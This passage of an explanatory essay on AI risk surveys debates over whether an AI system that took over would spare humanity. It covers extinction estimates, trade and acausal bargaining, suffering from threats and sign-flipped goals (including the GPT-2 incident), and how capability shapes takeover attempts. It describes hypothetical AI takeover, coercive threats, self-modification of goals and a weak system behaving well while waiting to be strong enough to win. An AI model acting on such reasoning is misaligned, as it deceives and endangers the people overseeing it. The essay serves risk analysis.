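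Christiano thinks the risk of a human-built rival would also take few resources to manage. In his view, even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. This seems to answer Soares's point about rivals if the system already holds all power, but killing people might be safer for a weaker system.

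Christiano argues that sparing humanity would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on preserving the environment, or on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

These estimates assume a patient system. If a system values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of what it can achieve by about 0.08%, which is roughly 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt points out that impatient systems have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. But once a system has taken over, even mild impatience could outweigh a slight preference for sparing people.

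### A low price still needs a reason

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky disputes the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He calculates that leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere just large enough to light Earth would mean giving up 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but he won't send it to a stranger just because he has so much more, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't give up the sunlight for that reason either.

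Yudkowsky argues that whether Arnault would pay depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. The same is true of whether an AI system would leave people enough sunlight to live. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. A system whose goals included keeping people alive could support them even if the solar system were much smaller.

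This is compatible with Christiano's reply. How much a system must give up to spare people matters a great deal if its goal gives them some weight, but if it gives them none, even a billionth or a trillionth of its resources is too much. The two disagree about how often a powerful system would give people no weight at all, which a calculation about sunlight can't settle.

Yudkowsky also assumes that the system always seeks more energy. A system that sought only a few gigawatts would have no reason to enclose the Sun. He expects more ambition partly because a company whose superintelligence escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody would count it as a failure and build another. This argument applies to systems that companies train and keep replacing, but not to a single goal drawn at random.

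His other reasons do apply to a random goal. A lazy system might find that building a successor that isn't lazy takes the least effort. And if a goal has a hundred separate parts, only one of them needs to be something the system can always do slightly better with more energy. If each part had a 5% chance of being like that, independently of the others, 99.4% of such goals would have at least one, compared with 5% of goals with a single part.

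### When slight concern is too slight

A system that cares slightly about people won't necessarily give them a small share of its resources, a commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues. If he values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, he spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. A billionth of the galaxies in reach might be a whole galaxy, and the system would compare people with the best use it could make of that galaxy's hundred billion stars.

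Another commenter on Greenblatt's original post gave an example that unintentionally illustrates how much this matters. In it, a system loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. The commenter thought this system would keep people alive, because killing all eight billion would lose it more utility than it could gain from the solar system. But it could gain the same eight billion units from eight million stars. If sparing people meant losing a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the system would lose 12,500 times as much utility by sparing them as by killing them, so it would kill everyone even though it gives their lives some weight.

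Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, in which a system is willing to give up a billionth of its resources however much it could do with that billionth. He thinks this kind is fairly natural. He says that even people with broadly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy.

The commenter thinks this describes people, or groups of agents who share a budget, better than it describes systems trained by reinforcement learning. Someone else suggests that the system might care equally little about so many things that people would have to compete for a billionth of its resources. If there were two billion such causes, it couldn't give a billionth to each.

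Greenblatt concedes that a system would not spare people at all if it cared only about how matter ends up arranged, because it would give no weight to the fact that they were using the matter first. Many of the random goals discussed so far are of this kind, because they assign a reward to each end state of the world, and that reward doesn't depend on who was there before.

### Greenblatt's estimate

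If AI systems take over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, averaging over the possibilities. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, counting only cases in which every human dies within 300 years as a result of the takeover. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would pay them to do it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The systems might be impatient, or several might be in a race where any that slowed down would fall behind. A system might also never act on such a low priority, as often happens with people and organisations. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 85% times 80%, or 68%, which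 he rounds to 70%.

Two adjustments make him more optimistic. He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the systems' resources, and this lowers the chance that the motive is too weak from 20% to about 15%. Some systems might also not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

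| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| A motive to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |

The three probabilities add up to 24%, or 22.5% if they are independent and can overlap. Greenblatt rounds this up to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected share of people killed, for a total of about half.

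The estimate is more transparent than most, but its numbers are not as precise as they look. Greenblatt doesn't derive the 85% or the 20% from anything more basic, and he says he ran out of time to explain the 85% in detail. Later, in the discussion of the notes, he raises the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and puts the chance of effective extinction at about 25%.

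Several people who answered him were more pessimistic. The commenter with the example about stars put the chance that the systems care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Another thought 25% was already a generous estimate of the chance that they turn out to be kind enough, and doubted that trade had even a 10% chance of leaving people straightforwardly alive. This commenter would have put the chance for trade below 1% if not for uncertainty about the reasoning. By contrast, a commenter on Soares's post had lowered their estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people from 50% to about 20%.

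A simplified calculation, which none of them made, shows how much depends on the first number. Suppose that a small motive to spare people is enough 80% of the time, and that expansion causes mass death in every other case. If *c* is the chance that the motive exists, then

$$P(\text{mass death from expansion})=1-0.8\,c.$$

With Greenblatt's 85%, the formula gives 32%, slightly higher than his own figure because it leaves out his two adjustments. With a chance of 12%, near the middle of the pessimistic commenter's range, it gives about 90%. Greenblatt and the commenter could differ this much even if they agreed on how much a system would give up by sparing people and how often systems are impatient.

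### What changes when the goal is random

Greenblatt's 85% isn't an estimate for a random goal. A system might itself come to care about people because its developers trained it on human writing and rewarded it for treating people well. A system with a randomly drawn goal wouldn't have that reason to care.

In the discussion, Greenblatt puts the chance that a system cares enough on its own at 35%. He puts the chance that trade would be enough at 75%, if the system takes account of trade with powers it can't contact and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost the same as his original figure. He acknowledges that they are correlated, since both depend on how common this kind of concern is among minds in general.

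The pessimistic commenter also divides the estimate, assigning 1% to concern that comes from training, 1% to trade with humans elsewhere, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. The results below use the same simplified formula with these numbers, taking 10% for trade with aliens.

| Source of the motive | Chance that it exists | Mass death from expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's original figure, training and trade | 85% | 32% |
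| Greenblatt's later figure, trade alone | 75% | 40% |
| Pessimistic commenter, training and trade | 12% | 90% |
| Pessimistic commenter, trade alone | 11% | 91% |
| Neither | 0% | 100% |

Removing training makes little difference in either case, because trade accounts for most of both estimates. The 75% is probably too high for a random goal, which may not meet Greenblatt's conditions. The formula also keeps his 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, though a random goal may well be less patient than a trained one.

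A random goal could still happen to include people. How often it does depends on the goal distribution, and the results are more extreme because sparing people takes so few resources. Suppose a system's goal assigns a value of 1 to all the resources in reach, sparing people uses a billionth of them, and people's survival adds a uniformly random value between −1 and 1. The system spares people whenever that added value is greater than a billionth, which happens almost exactly half the time. In nearly all the other cases, the added value is negative, so the goal favors people's deaths even apart from the resources. Only one goal in two billion leads the system to kill people purely for the resources.

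Under this distribution, every goal includes some preference about whether people survive, so Christiano's claim that tiny preferences decide the outcome is correct and Soares's argument about resources is almost irrelevant. If only one goal in a thousand included such a preference, and those goals were evenly divided between favouring and opposing people's survival, the chance that the system spares them would fall from 50% to 0.05%. The other 99.9% of goals would be indifferent, and Soares's argument would apply fully to any of them that always benefit from more resources. Even a goal that favours people's survival may not favour good living conditions for them.

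### Whether trade could protect people

Trade is an attractive protection because it doesn't require the system to care about people. A system whose goal is to get paperclips would spare people if someone offered it enough paperclips.

The simplest version, in which people earn their survival by working, probably fails. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives the example of Freedonia, which needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, and Sylvania, which needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

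The calculation assumes that the people of Sylvania survive whatever happens. It doesn't compare what they produce with what Freedonia could produce on their land. A system with all the power could make that comparison, and it would keep people as workers only if they produced more from their share of sunlight than its own machines could.

An indifferent system might keep humans alive, or store scans of their brains, in case it one day meets aliens who would trade for them. Soares finds the sale of scans plausible, and he says he doesn't confidently rule out people ending up in an alien zoo. He left such cases out because they aren't what most people have in mind when they ask why an AI system wouldn't just leave them alone.

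Stranger proposals involve agents that the system can never meet. In *acausal trade*, two agents who can't communicate each work out what the other would do and act on the result. Suppose the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, and in some other branch of the universe humans kept control of their AI systems. Those humans could decide to make some paperclips for any paperclip maximiser in another branch that spares the humans there. If the maximiser can predict this decision, and the humans can predict its response, each side has a reason to keep the bargain.

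The pessimistic commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that humanity may succeed in so few branches that it has very little to offer. Here too, it helps that human survival would take few resources. If humans keep control in one branch for every thousand that AI systems take over, and every branch has equal resources, they could give each of the thousand systems a billionth of a branch's resources by giving up a millionth of their own. They would have to give up a thousandth if they succeeded in one branch for every million, and everything they have only if they succeeded in one for every billion.

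In another method Christiano suggests, people who kept control could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. A system that really had won couldn't rule out being in such a test. If the reward were worth a tenth of everything the system hoped to achieve, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of being tested would be enough to make sparing people worthwhile.

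One of Greenblatt's critics in the discussion objects that, as with Pascal's wager, the calculation changes if someone else might reward the opposite behaviour. The critic argues that some buyers might want humans frozen in their original state, or kept in a pleasant zoo, more than they want them free. Greenblatt answers that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider about as bad as death. The critic thinks aliens could care about so many things that their wishes are unlikely to match those of the people now alive.

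Even if these arrangements work, trade would protect people only under some goals. The system has to want something that the other party can supply. A system that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre wouldn't accept resources elsewhere instead, and an impatient system wouldn't wait to meet aliens. For acausal trade, the system must also care about what happens in places it will never observe. A paperclip maximiser might care about those places, but a system that only wants a high number in its own memory wouldn't. The distant humans would also have to work out what the system wanted, which is harder if its goal was drawn at random.

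The system must also accept this way of reasoning before its factories make Earth uninhabitable. Soares says one common argument for cooperating with distant agents has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that the system could make such trades in time, at least if the takeover hadn't already killed most people.

The buyer also affects what survives a trade. Scanned brains suit more buyers than living people do, because the system can store them using few resources and run them later in whatever conditions the buyer prefers. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person would still object to it after reflection, or if nobody ever runs the scan. He expects a system that had made the scans to run at least some of them if it had any motive to, because doing so would take almost no resources.

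## Which goals would produce suffering

A system that kept scans of human brains could later run them in conditions the people scanned would have found unbearable. Futures in which humans die out could therefore differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent large-scale suffering, made this point in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016).

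An AI system could cause suffering on an astronomical scale in at least four ways. Its goal might rank suffering highly. It might be indifferent to suffering and cause it while pursuing something else. It might get into a conflict with another powerful agent, and one of them might carry out a threat. Or its goal might be a near miss, one that refers to what people value but gets an important part wrong or reverses it.

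### Suffering as the goal

A system with a random goal causes suffering for its own sake only if the goal refers to minds that can suffer and ranks their suffering above everything else the system could bring about. Few goals do both. In the draw over 1,000 end states, torment ranked first 0.1% of the time. If goals with shorter descriptions are more likely, the share of such goals again depends on the language used to describe them.

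If every goal is as likely as its opposite, goals that favour suffering are as common as goals that oppose it. However, a system that only wanted to minimise suffering could do so by killing every creature that can suffer. It would take a goal of maximising happiness to balance a goal of maximising suffering. According to Sotala and Gloor, the researcher Carl Shulman has considered civilisations that build computers to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering take the same energy to produce, even a weak bias towards benevolence, which people may have but a random draw lacks, would make total happiness larger than total suffering.

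Rare goals that aim at suffering still matter because a system with such a goal would use all its resources to pursue it. If an indifferent system caused suffering with a millionth of its resources, a system that aimed at suffering would cause at least a million times as much. A one-in-a-million chance of a system that aims at suffering would then add at least as much expected suffering as the certainty of an indifferent one.

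### Suffering as a by-product

An indifferent system might create minds because they are useful. Evolution has produced pain, or something like it, in many kinds of animals, so Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to make an agent avoid damage. A system that needed vast numbers of worker robots or programs might build them to feel pain for the same reason. Tomasik, a researcher who writes about reducing suffering, calls such programs *suffering subroutines*.

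These workers might have little happiness to make up for the pain. In one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape in the case of fear, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills, friendships and possessions over time. A system that wanted to stay in control might not benefit from workers who built up their own resources, so it might make them able to feel fear but not joy.

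Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. A system trying to understand human psychology could simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through many situations and then delete them. It could also simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how likely it was to meet other civilisations, which would repeat the suffering of wild animals.

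These uses needn't take up much of a system's resources. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If a system used a billionth of that capacity for simulations, and one simulated mind in a million was in severe pain, ten billion minds would be suffering at once, more than the number of people alive today. With the same proportions, a galaxy of a hundred billion stars would contain 10<sup>21</sup> suffering minds.

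All this depends on whether programs can suffer, which nobody knows. The simpler the processes that can suffer, the more likely a system is to create them unintentionally. If suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, most worker programs won't have it. If programs can't suffer at all, only biological creatures are at risk, and an indifferent system has much less reason to create them.

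Suffering minds also have to be the efficient choice, and there are arguments on both sides:

- Bostrom worries that anxious or unhappy minds might turn out to be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects simulated human workers to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy.
- The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that are motivated by differences between greater and lesser pleasure, which would never need to suffer.
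- Ben West argues that people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy". Farmers slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals in 2012 because that was the cheapest way to produce meat, and if growing meat from cells became cheaper, the same desire for efficiency could end the practice.

West's argument is more reassuring about people than about an indifferent system. People who dislike cruelty will look for an alternative and pay a little extra for it, whereas an indifferent system would switch only if the alternative was at least as efficient. However, a system that could redesign minds from scratch would have far more alternatives than a farmer does, and it might well find workers that respond to damage without feeling anything.

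Indifferent goals also differ in how much reason they give a system to simulate minds. A machine that computes digits of pi needs to understand engineering much more than psychology, and once nobody on Earth can oppose it, its main reason to simulate minds might be to prepare for aliens. A system whose goal was to predict human choices as accurately as possible would have reason to simulate people forever.

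Goals that people might approve of can also produce suffering. A system that cared only about humans could be indifferent to pain in its own worker programs. Sotala and Gloor consider a system that tries to maximise total happiness minus total suffering. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives, so a one-day delay would lose about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup>. If designing robots that couldn't suffer took an extra day, the system might send billions of robots that could suffer to avoid the delay.

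An indifferent system therefore wouldn't obviously cause more suffering than a human-controlled civilisation. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* leaves open whether a takeover by a rogue AI would lead to more expected suffering than other scenarios.

### Threats that someone carries out

An indifferent system gains nothing from pain itself, but it might gain from threatening to cause pain if another agent cares enough to make concessions. Such a threat leads to suffering only if the system carries it out. That would seem to mean someone made a mistake, because both sides would usually have been better off making a deal.

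In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton draws on political scientists' explanations of war to identify three main reasons rational agents could still end up in conflict. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human-level or greater ability across most tasks.)

One reason a system might carry out a threat is that the target has private information about whether it will give in. Suppose the system thinks its target has a 90% chance of giving in. The system gains 10 if the target gives in and loses 20 if it has to carry out the threat. Making the threat has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the system makes it. If its estimate is right, one such threat in ten is carried out and causes suffering. The system would not have made that threat if it had known the target would refuse.

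Another cause is that agents may be unable to make binding promises. For example, a country might attack a rival that will soon be stronger. Both would prefer that the rival promise not to use its strength, but nothing would hold the rival to that promise later.

The remaining cause is miscoordination. Two systems might each commit to taking at least 60% of some resource, and to punishing anyone who refuses, before either knows what the other has done. They can't both get 60%, and the credibility of their commitments makes the result worse because each would carry out its punishment.

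Capable systems might have better ways to avoid conflict than governments do. Two systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or they could build a new system together whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives several reasons why this might not be enough. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect each other. A system that took the time to make itself easier to inspect might fall behind its rivals. The intentions of a whole civilisation might be too complicated to verify. Agents would still sometimes have to make commitments before knowing what others had committed to. Making commitments more credible could even make matters worse by encouraging agents to make more threats.

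*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that a system in this kind of bargaining might change its own goal to make more effective threats and promises, or to resist blackmail. Other agents would need to see at least part of the goal. A system that started with an indifferent goal might therefore end up with one that ranks carrying out a threat above backing down. Because the change would depend on the system's intelligence and its opponents, Miller and colleagues think it conflicts with the orthogonality thesis.

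Some agents might also find conflict worthwhile for its own sake. Clifton describes pure spite as acting as if to minimise another agent's utility. He thinks this is unlikely, but a milder form would make an agent more willing to fight. A random draw would rarely produce even the milder form, because the goal would have to refer to what another agent wants. Training might produce it more easily. If developers score a system on its lead over an opponent, an action that lowers the system's points by 1 and the opponent's by 3 raises that score by 2. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions unpublished experiments on whether training systems on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other settings too.

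One proposed safeguard is a *surrogate goal*. Developers would make a system respond to threats of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it responds to threats against what they care about. A blackmailer could then get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds, and if negotiations failed, the blackmailer would simulate clouds instead of tormenting minds. This works only if the blackmailer believes that the system really has the surrogate goal.

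The safeguard matters most for systems with good goals, because nobody gains by threatening to cause suffering unless someone powerful cares about it. Sotala and Gloor discuss *fallback goals*, simple goals that would take over if a system's main goal failed a safety check. They warn developers that if a system's fallback goal were to reduce suffering, which sounds ideal, rival systems could create suffering to coerce it.

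### Nearly right goals

Systems with near-miss goals can cause suffering even when there is nobody to threaten. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik illustrates this with two imaginary systems, SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds.

Tomasik gives a toy example, which he hopes is unrealistic, of an AI called SignFlip. It contains a perfect description of human values, *V*, and its developers tell it to maximise *V*. An error reverses the sign, so it maximises −*V* instead and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. With this kind of error, a more accurate description of human values leads to a worse result.

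MisconfiguredMinds is supposed to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its definition of happiness is slightly wrong, so the creatures it makes have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than in SignFlip, because suffering isn't the system's goal, but the suffering would still fill the universe.

He also gives a human example of a reversed message. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked whether an email warning about Podesta's Gmail account was real. Charles Delavan, another aide, replied that it was "a legitimate email", and later said he had meant to write "illegitimate". Hackers got into the account. A reply of random letters would have done no harm, because nobody could have acted on it.

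A system might learn human values accurately, but from people whose values had terrible consequences. Sotala and Gloor mention Victorian opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth, who feared that it would cause improper sexual dreams and considered this worse than the pain. A system that gave too much weight to opinions like these could cause great suffering even though its values came from humans.

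### The sign error in GPT-2

A sign error has reversed the training of a real AI system. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a language model with 774 million parameters to write text that people would rate highly. One task called for text with a positive tone. The training rewarded the model based on human ratings and penalized it for straying from natural language.

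A change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the training began to favour text that people would rate badly. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. According to OpenAI, the resulting model was optimized for the worst ratings while still writing natural language. OpenAI had told its human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only that, even when the text it was continuing was innocent.

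The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only when the training had finished. They suggested that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop a production line, could have prevented the problem by letting any rater stop the training.

The incident is good evidence that sign errors happen in practice and that a reversed objective can produce something worse than nonsense. The output was so bad because the model could still write and the ratings contained accurate information about what people disliked.

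It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The model only produced text. It had no plan to affect the world, and nobody was in pain. Its output was the worst possible only by the standard of OpenAI's rating instructions. Anyone who looked at a few samples would have noticed the problem. A similar error in a more powerful system would probably be just as obvious if it were present from the start, because early versions would fail every test. An error would be more dangerous if it appeared only after testing, or only in situations the tests didn't cover.

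### Keeping a design away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky calls an outcome *hyperexistential* if it is worse than a system quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. His principle of separation from hyperexistential risk is that designers should keep a system far from any design that would cause such an outcome, where distance is roughly how much would have to go wrong to turn one design into the other. A system that maximises a complete description of human values is close to such a design, because a single flipped sign would make it minimise those values instead.

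Engineers usually try to prevent an error, not to make a design that is far from one that would produce it. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34, for example, is very close to one that gets −34. Yudkowsky thinks prevention is also the best anyone can do about extinction, because any system powerful enough to be useful would be close to one that could destroy the world. Designers may be able to stay much further from outcomes worse than death, because most simple goals would kill people and only a few would do anything worse.

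He considers and rejects a trick that resembles a surrogate goal. Designers could tell the system that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If the sign of its goal flipped, the system would fill the universe with such paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips, and a blackmailer would threaten to make the paper instead of hurting people. But the system might realise that nobody would make the paper if its goal didn't mention it. It would then have a reason to remove this part of the goal from any successor it built. A more stable version would use a harmless event that would occasionally happen anyway, and give it enough weight that the system would prevent it but not so much that it would distract the system from everything else.

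Yudkowsky prefers not to give an AI system information about which outcomes are worse than death. An early system could do limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. It wouldn't need a complete description of human values for this, so reversing its goal wouldn't identify anything worse than death. If the system learned from labelled examples, people could label both death and fates worse than death "bad". OpenAI did nearly the opposite when it singled out one kind of text for very low ratings.

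One drawback of this approach is that a system that gives death and torment the same label has no reason to prefer a quick death for people when one of the two is unavoidable. The approach is also hard to apply to a system trained on human writing, because such a system learns what suffering is whatever goal it ends up with. Developers might still be able to keep the worst outcomes out of that goal.

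### Why the best and worst outcomes may rise together

Very good and very bad goals both depend on the concept of welfare, so teaching a system that concept could make both more likely. In an invented model, let *x* be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much developers have done to give a system human values. The system's goal has probability *x* of being about the welfare of minds. A goal of that kind specifies their welfare correctly with probability *x* and is otherwise a near miss, so the probability of a near miss is *x*(1 − *x*).

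| Progress (*x*) | Right goal | Near miss | Indifferent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 19% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 19% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Up to the halfway point, right goals and near misses both become more common. Reducing Suffering compares this pattern to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no tax at rates of 0% and 100% and the most somewhere in between. More work on giving systems human values could raise or lower the risk of a near miss, depending on which side of the peak developers are on. Tomasik would rather support research aimed specifically at near misses than try to change the total amount of that work.

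The height of the peak depends on how quickly the chance of getting the details right rises. If that chance were 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>3</sup>, which rises faster at first, near misses would peak at about 11% instead of 25%. Neither number is an estimate for real systems. A near miss needn't be terrible, since a goal slightly wrong about music could still lead to a future most people would enjoy.

Tomasik himself doubts that near misses lead to more suffering overall. MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, whereas nothing in a paperclip maximiser's goal would rule out simulating torture if the results were useful. A near-miss system might also misunderstand sentience so badly that it created very little of it. But he adds that systems like SignFlip might be destructive enough to make near misses the greater danger, even if such systems were very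 unlikely.

Ordinary engineering could prevent the simplest sign errors. Computers can detect and correct bits flipped by cosmic rays, and separate teams can write the same objective and compare the results. These precautions work less well against subtle mistakes about what happiness is, since every team might share them.

Near misses also have a strange implication for people who want an AI system to share their concern about suffering. Suppose that without this concern, the future would contain a millionth of all the suffering that could exist. If the concern becomes part of the system's goal, the system prevents all suffering, unless a sign error makes it create as much as possible. With probability *p* of a sign error, the expected change in suffering, as a share of the maximum, is

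$$p\,(1-10^{-6})-(1-p)\,10^{-6}=p-10^{-6}.$$

Including the concern therefore does more harm than good if *p* is greater than one in a million. If the future would otherwise contain 1% of the maximum, the threshold would be 1%. A goal of maximising happiness doesn't raise the same problem, because reversing it can't remove much happiness if happiness is rare by default. Tomasik calls his version of the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether the conclusion is true.

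A goal that counted only happiness would be safer in SignFlip, where the goal is reversed, because the system would remove happiness but have no reason to create suffering. The same goal would be dangerous in MisconfiguredMinds, because it would give the system a reason to fill the universe with minds that were supposed to be happy but might suffer instead. A goal of minimising suffering would be safe in MisconfiguredMinds, because the system wouldn't create those minds, but it would be catastrophic in SignFlip, because the system would try to maximise suffering.

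### Weighing extinction against suffering

How much these possibilities matter depends on how bad they are compared with extinction. Suppose a random goal has a 99% chance of leading to extinction, a 0.1% chance of leading to a suffering outcome, and otherwise does no harm. If extinction has a badness of 1 and the suffering outcome has a badness of 10,000, extinction contributes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 to the expected badness. The suffering outcome contributes 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, about ten times as much, even though it is 990 times less likely.

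Suffering and extinction contribute equally to the expected badness when the suffering outcome is 990 times as bad as extinction. The table shows the share of expected badness that comes from suffering, at the original probability and at one hundredth of it.

| Badness of suffering compared with extinction | Suffering has probability 0.1% | Suffering has probability 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
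| 100 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 990 | 50% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 91% |

Different ethical views give very different ratios. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, consider a future of 10<sup>20</sup> miserable people as bad as a future of 10<sup>20</sup> happy people is good. If the good future scores +1 and extinction 0, this suffering outcome scores −1. Extinction is then 1 point worse than the good future and the suffering outcome is 2 points worse, so the ratio is 2 and extinction accounts for nearly all the expected badness. For them, the ratio would reach 10,000 only if the suffering outcome contained 9,999 times as much misery as the good future contained happiness.

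Others think it is more important to make existing people happy than to create new happy people. On one version of this view, extinction is bad because about eight billion people die, not because future generations never exist. If a life of torment is as bad as a death, 80 trillion such lives would be 10,000 times as bad as extinction. These scenarios can involve far more lives, and 10<sup>25</sup> tormented minds around a single star would make the ratio about 10<sup>15</sup>. But the view is hard to make consistent. Sotala and Gloor quote the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who finds it remarkably difficult to formulate an acceptable theory in which adding people is neutral.

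Other views also give suffering extra weight. Prioritarians hold that helping someone matters more the worse off they are. In some Buddhist and Epicurean thought, happiness is the absence of suffering, so a universe without anyone in it lacks nothing. Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On the strictest version, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture on a vast scale matters more than the certain loss of any amount of happiness. Many people would reject the belief for that reason, although they might still agree that the happiness of a majority can't justify the torture of a few.

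The idea that some lives are worse than death is less controversial. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients in which most said incontinence or depending on a feeding tube would be worse than dying. These were mostly predictions about conditions the patients didn't have, and people often adapt to hardship better than they expect. Residents of Calcutta's slums, for example, report more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might suppose. But people seem unlikely to be able to adapt to the torment described in SignFlip, because the system would design it to prevent that.

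"Suffering outcome" also covers futures that deserve very different scores. Suppose that 10<sup>25</sup> people are alive and one in a billion is in torment. Those 10<sup>16</sup> victims would be more than a million times Earth's present population, so the future would meet the definition of an s-risk. But if everyone else was happy, a classical utilitarian would consider it almost perfect. Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish such cases from *net suffering outcomes*, in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. The worst are *pan-generational*, with miserable lives outnumbering happy ones across all of history and the future.

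Someone who is unsure which ethical view is right might average the ratios. With 90% confidence in a ratio of 2 and 10% in a ratio of 10,000, the average is about 1,002, just enough for suffering to outweigh extinction at the original probabilities. Averaging gives great influence to whichever view has the largest ratio. It also assumes that different views measure badness in the same units, which is hard to justify.

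Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce either the risk of extinction or the risk of suffering without increasing the other, rather than risking extinction to prevent suffering. People with different ethical views could support such measures together.

The same reasoning applies to the choice at the start between a random system and a trained one. The random system was better if the suffering outcome was more than 89 times as bad as the good future was good, but only assuming that a random system would never cause suffering. If one in a hundred random systems caused equally bad suffering as a by-product instead of just extinction, both systems would carry the same 1% risk. The trained system would then be better no matter how much weight we gave to suffering, because it would be far more likely to lead to a good future.

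## How capability changes the outcome

Most of the outcomes described so far involve a system that nobody can stop. A weaker system with the same goal would act differently, because it could bring about fewer outcomes and people could still switch it off. There are several arguments that, at least for some goals, the danger rises with capability at first and then partly falls.

To test this, we can keep the goal distribution fixed and raise capability through four levels:

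- **Too weak to affect much:** the system can do its assigned work and little else.
- **Able to do harm but not to win:** it could cause a disaster, but people would recover and regain control.
- **Able to win only by force or against rivals:** it has a real chance of taking over, but people or other AI systems could still defeat it.
- **Securely dominant:** nothing on Earth can threaten it.

The levels describe a system's strength relative to its opponents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares what AI systems can do with what people can do to monitor, restrain and interrupt them, and rejects the simple claim that a more capable AI is a more dangerous one. A system can become more capable without reaching the next level if defences improve as fast as it does. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, so the comparison can't be used to determine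 which level a real system has reached.

### Too weak to affect much

If the system is weak, nearly every goal leads to no serious harm. In the earlier shutdown example, most random goals gave even a weak system a reason to stay on. But according to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, attempting a takeover is rational only if the system sees a realistic chance of success. A weak system that overestimated its chances might try anyway, but it would do little damage.

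Good behaviour at this level is weak evidence about the goal, because a system that knows it would lose a fight has a reason to do its job well and wait until it is stronger.

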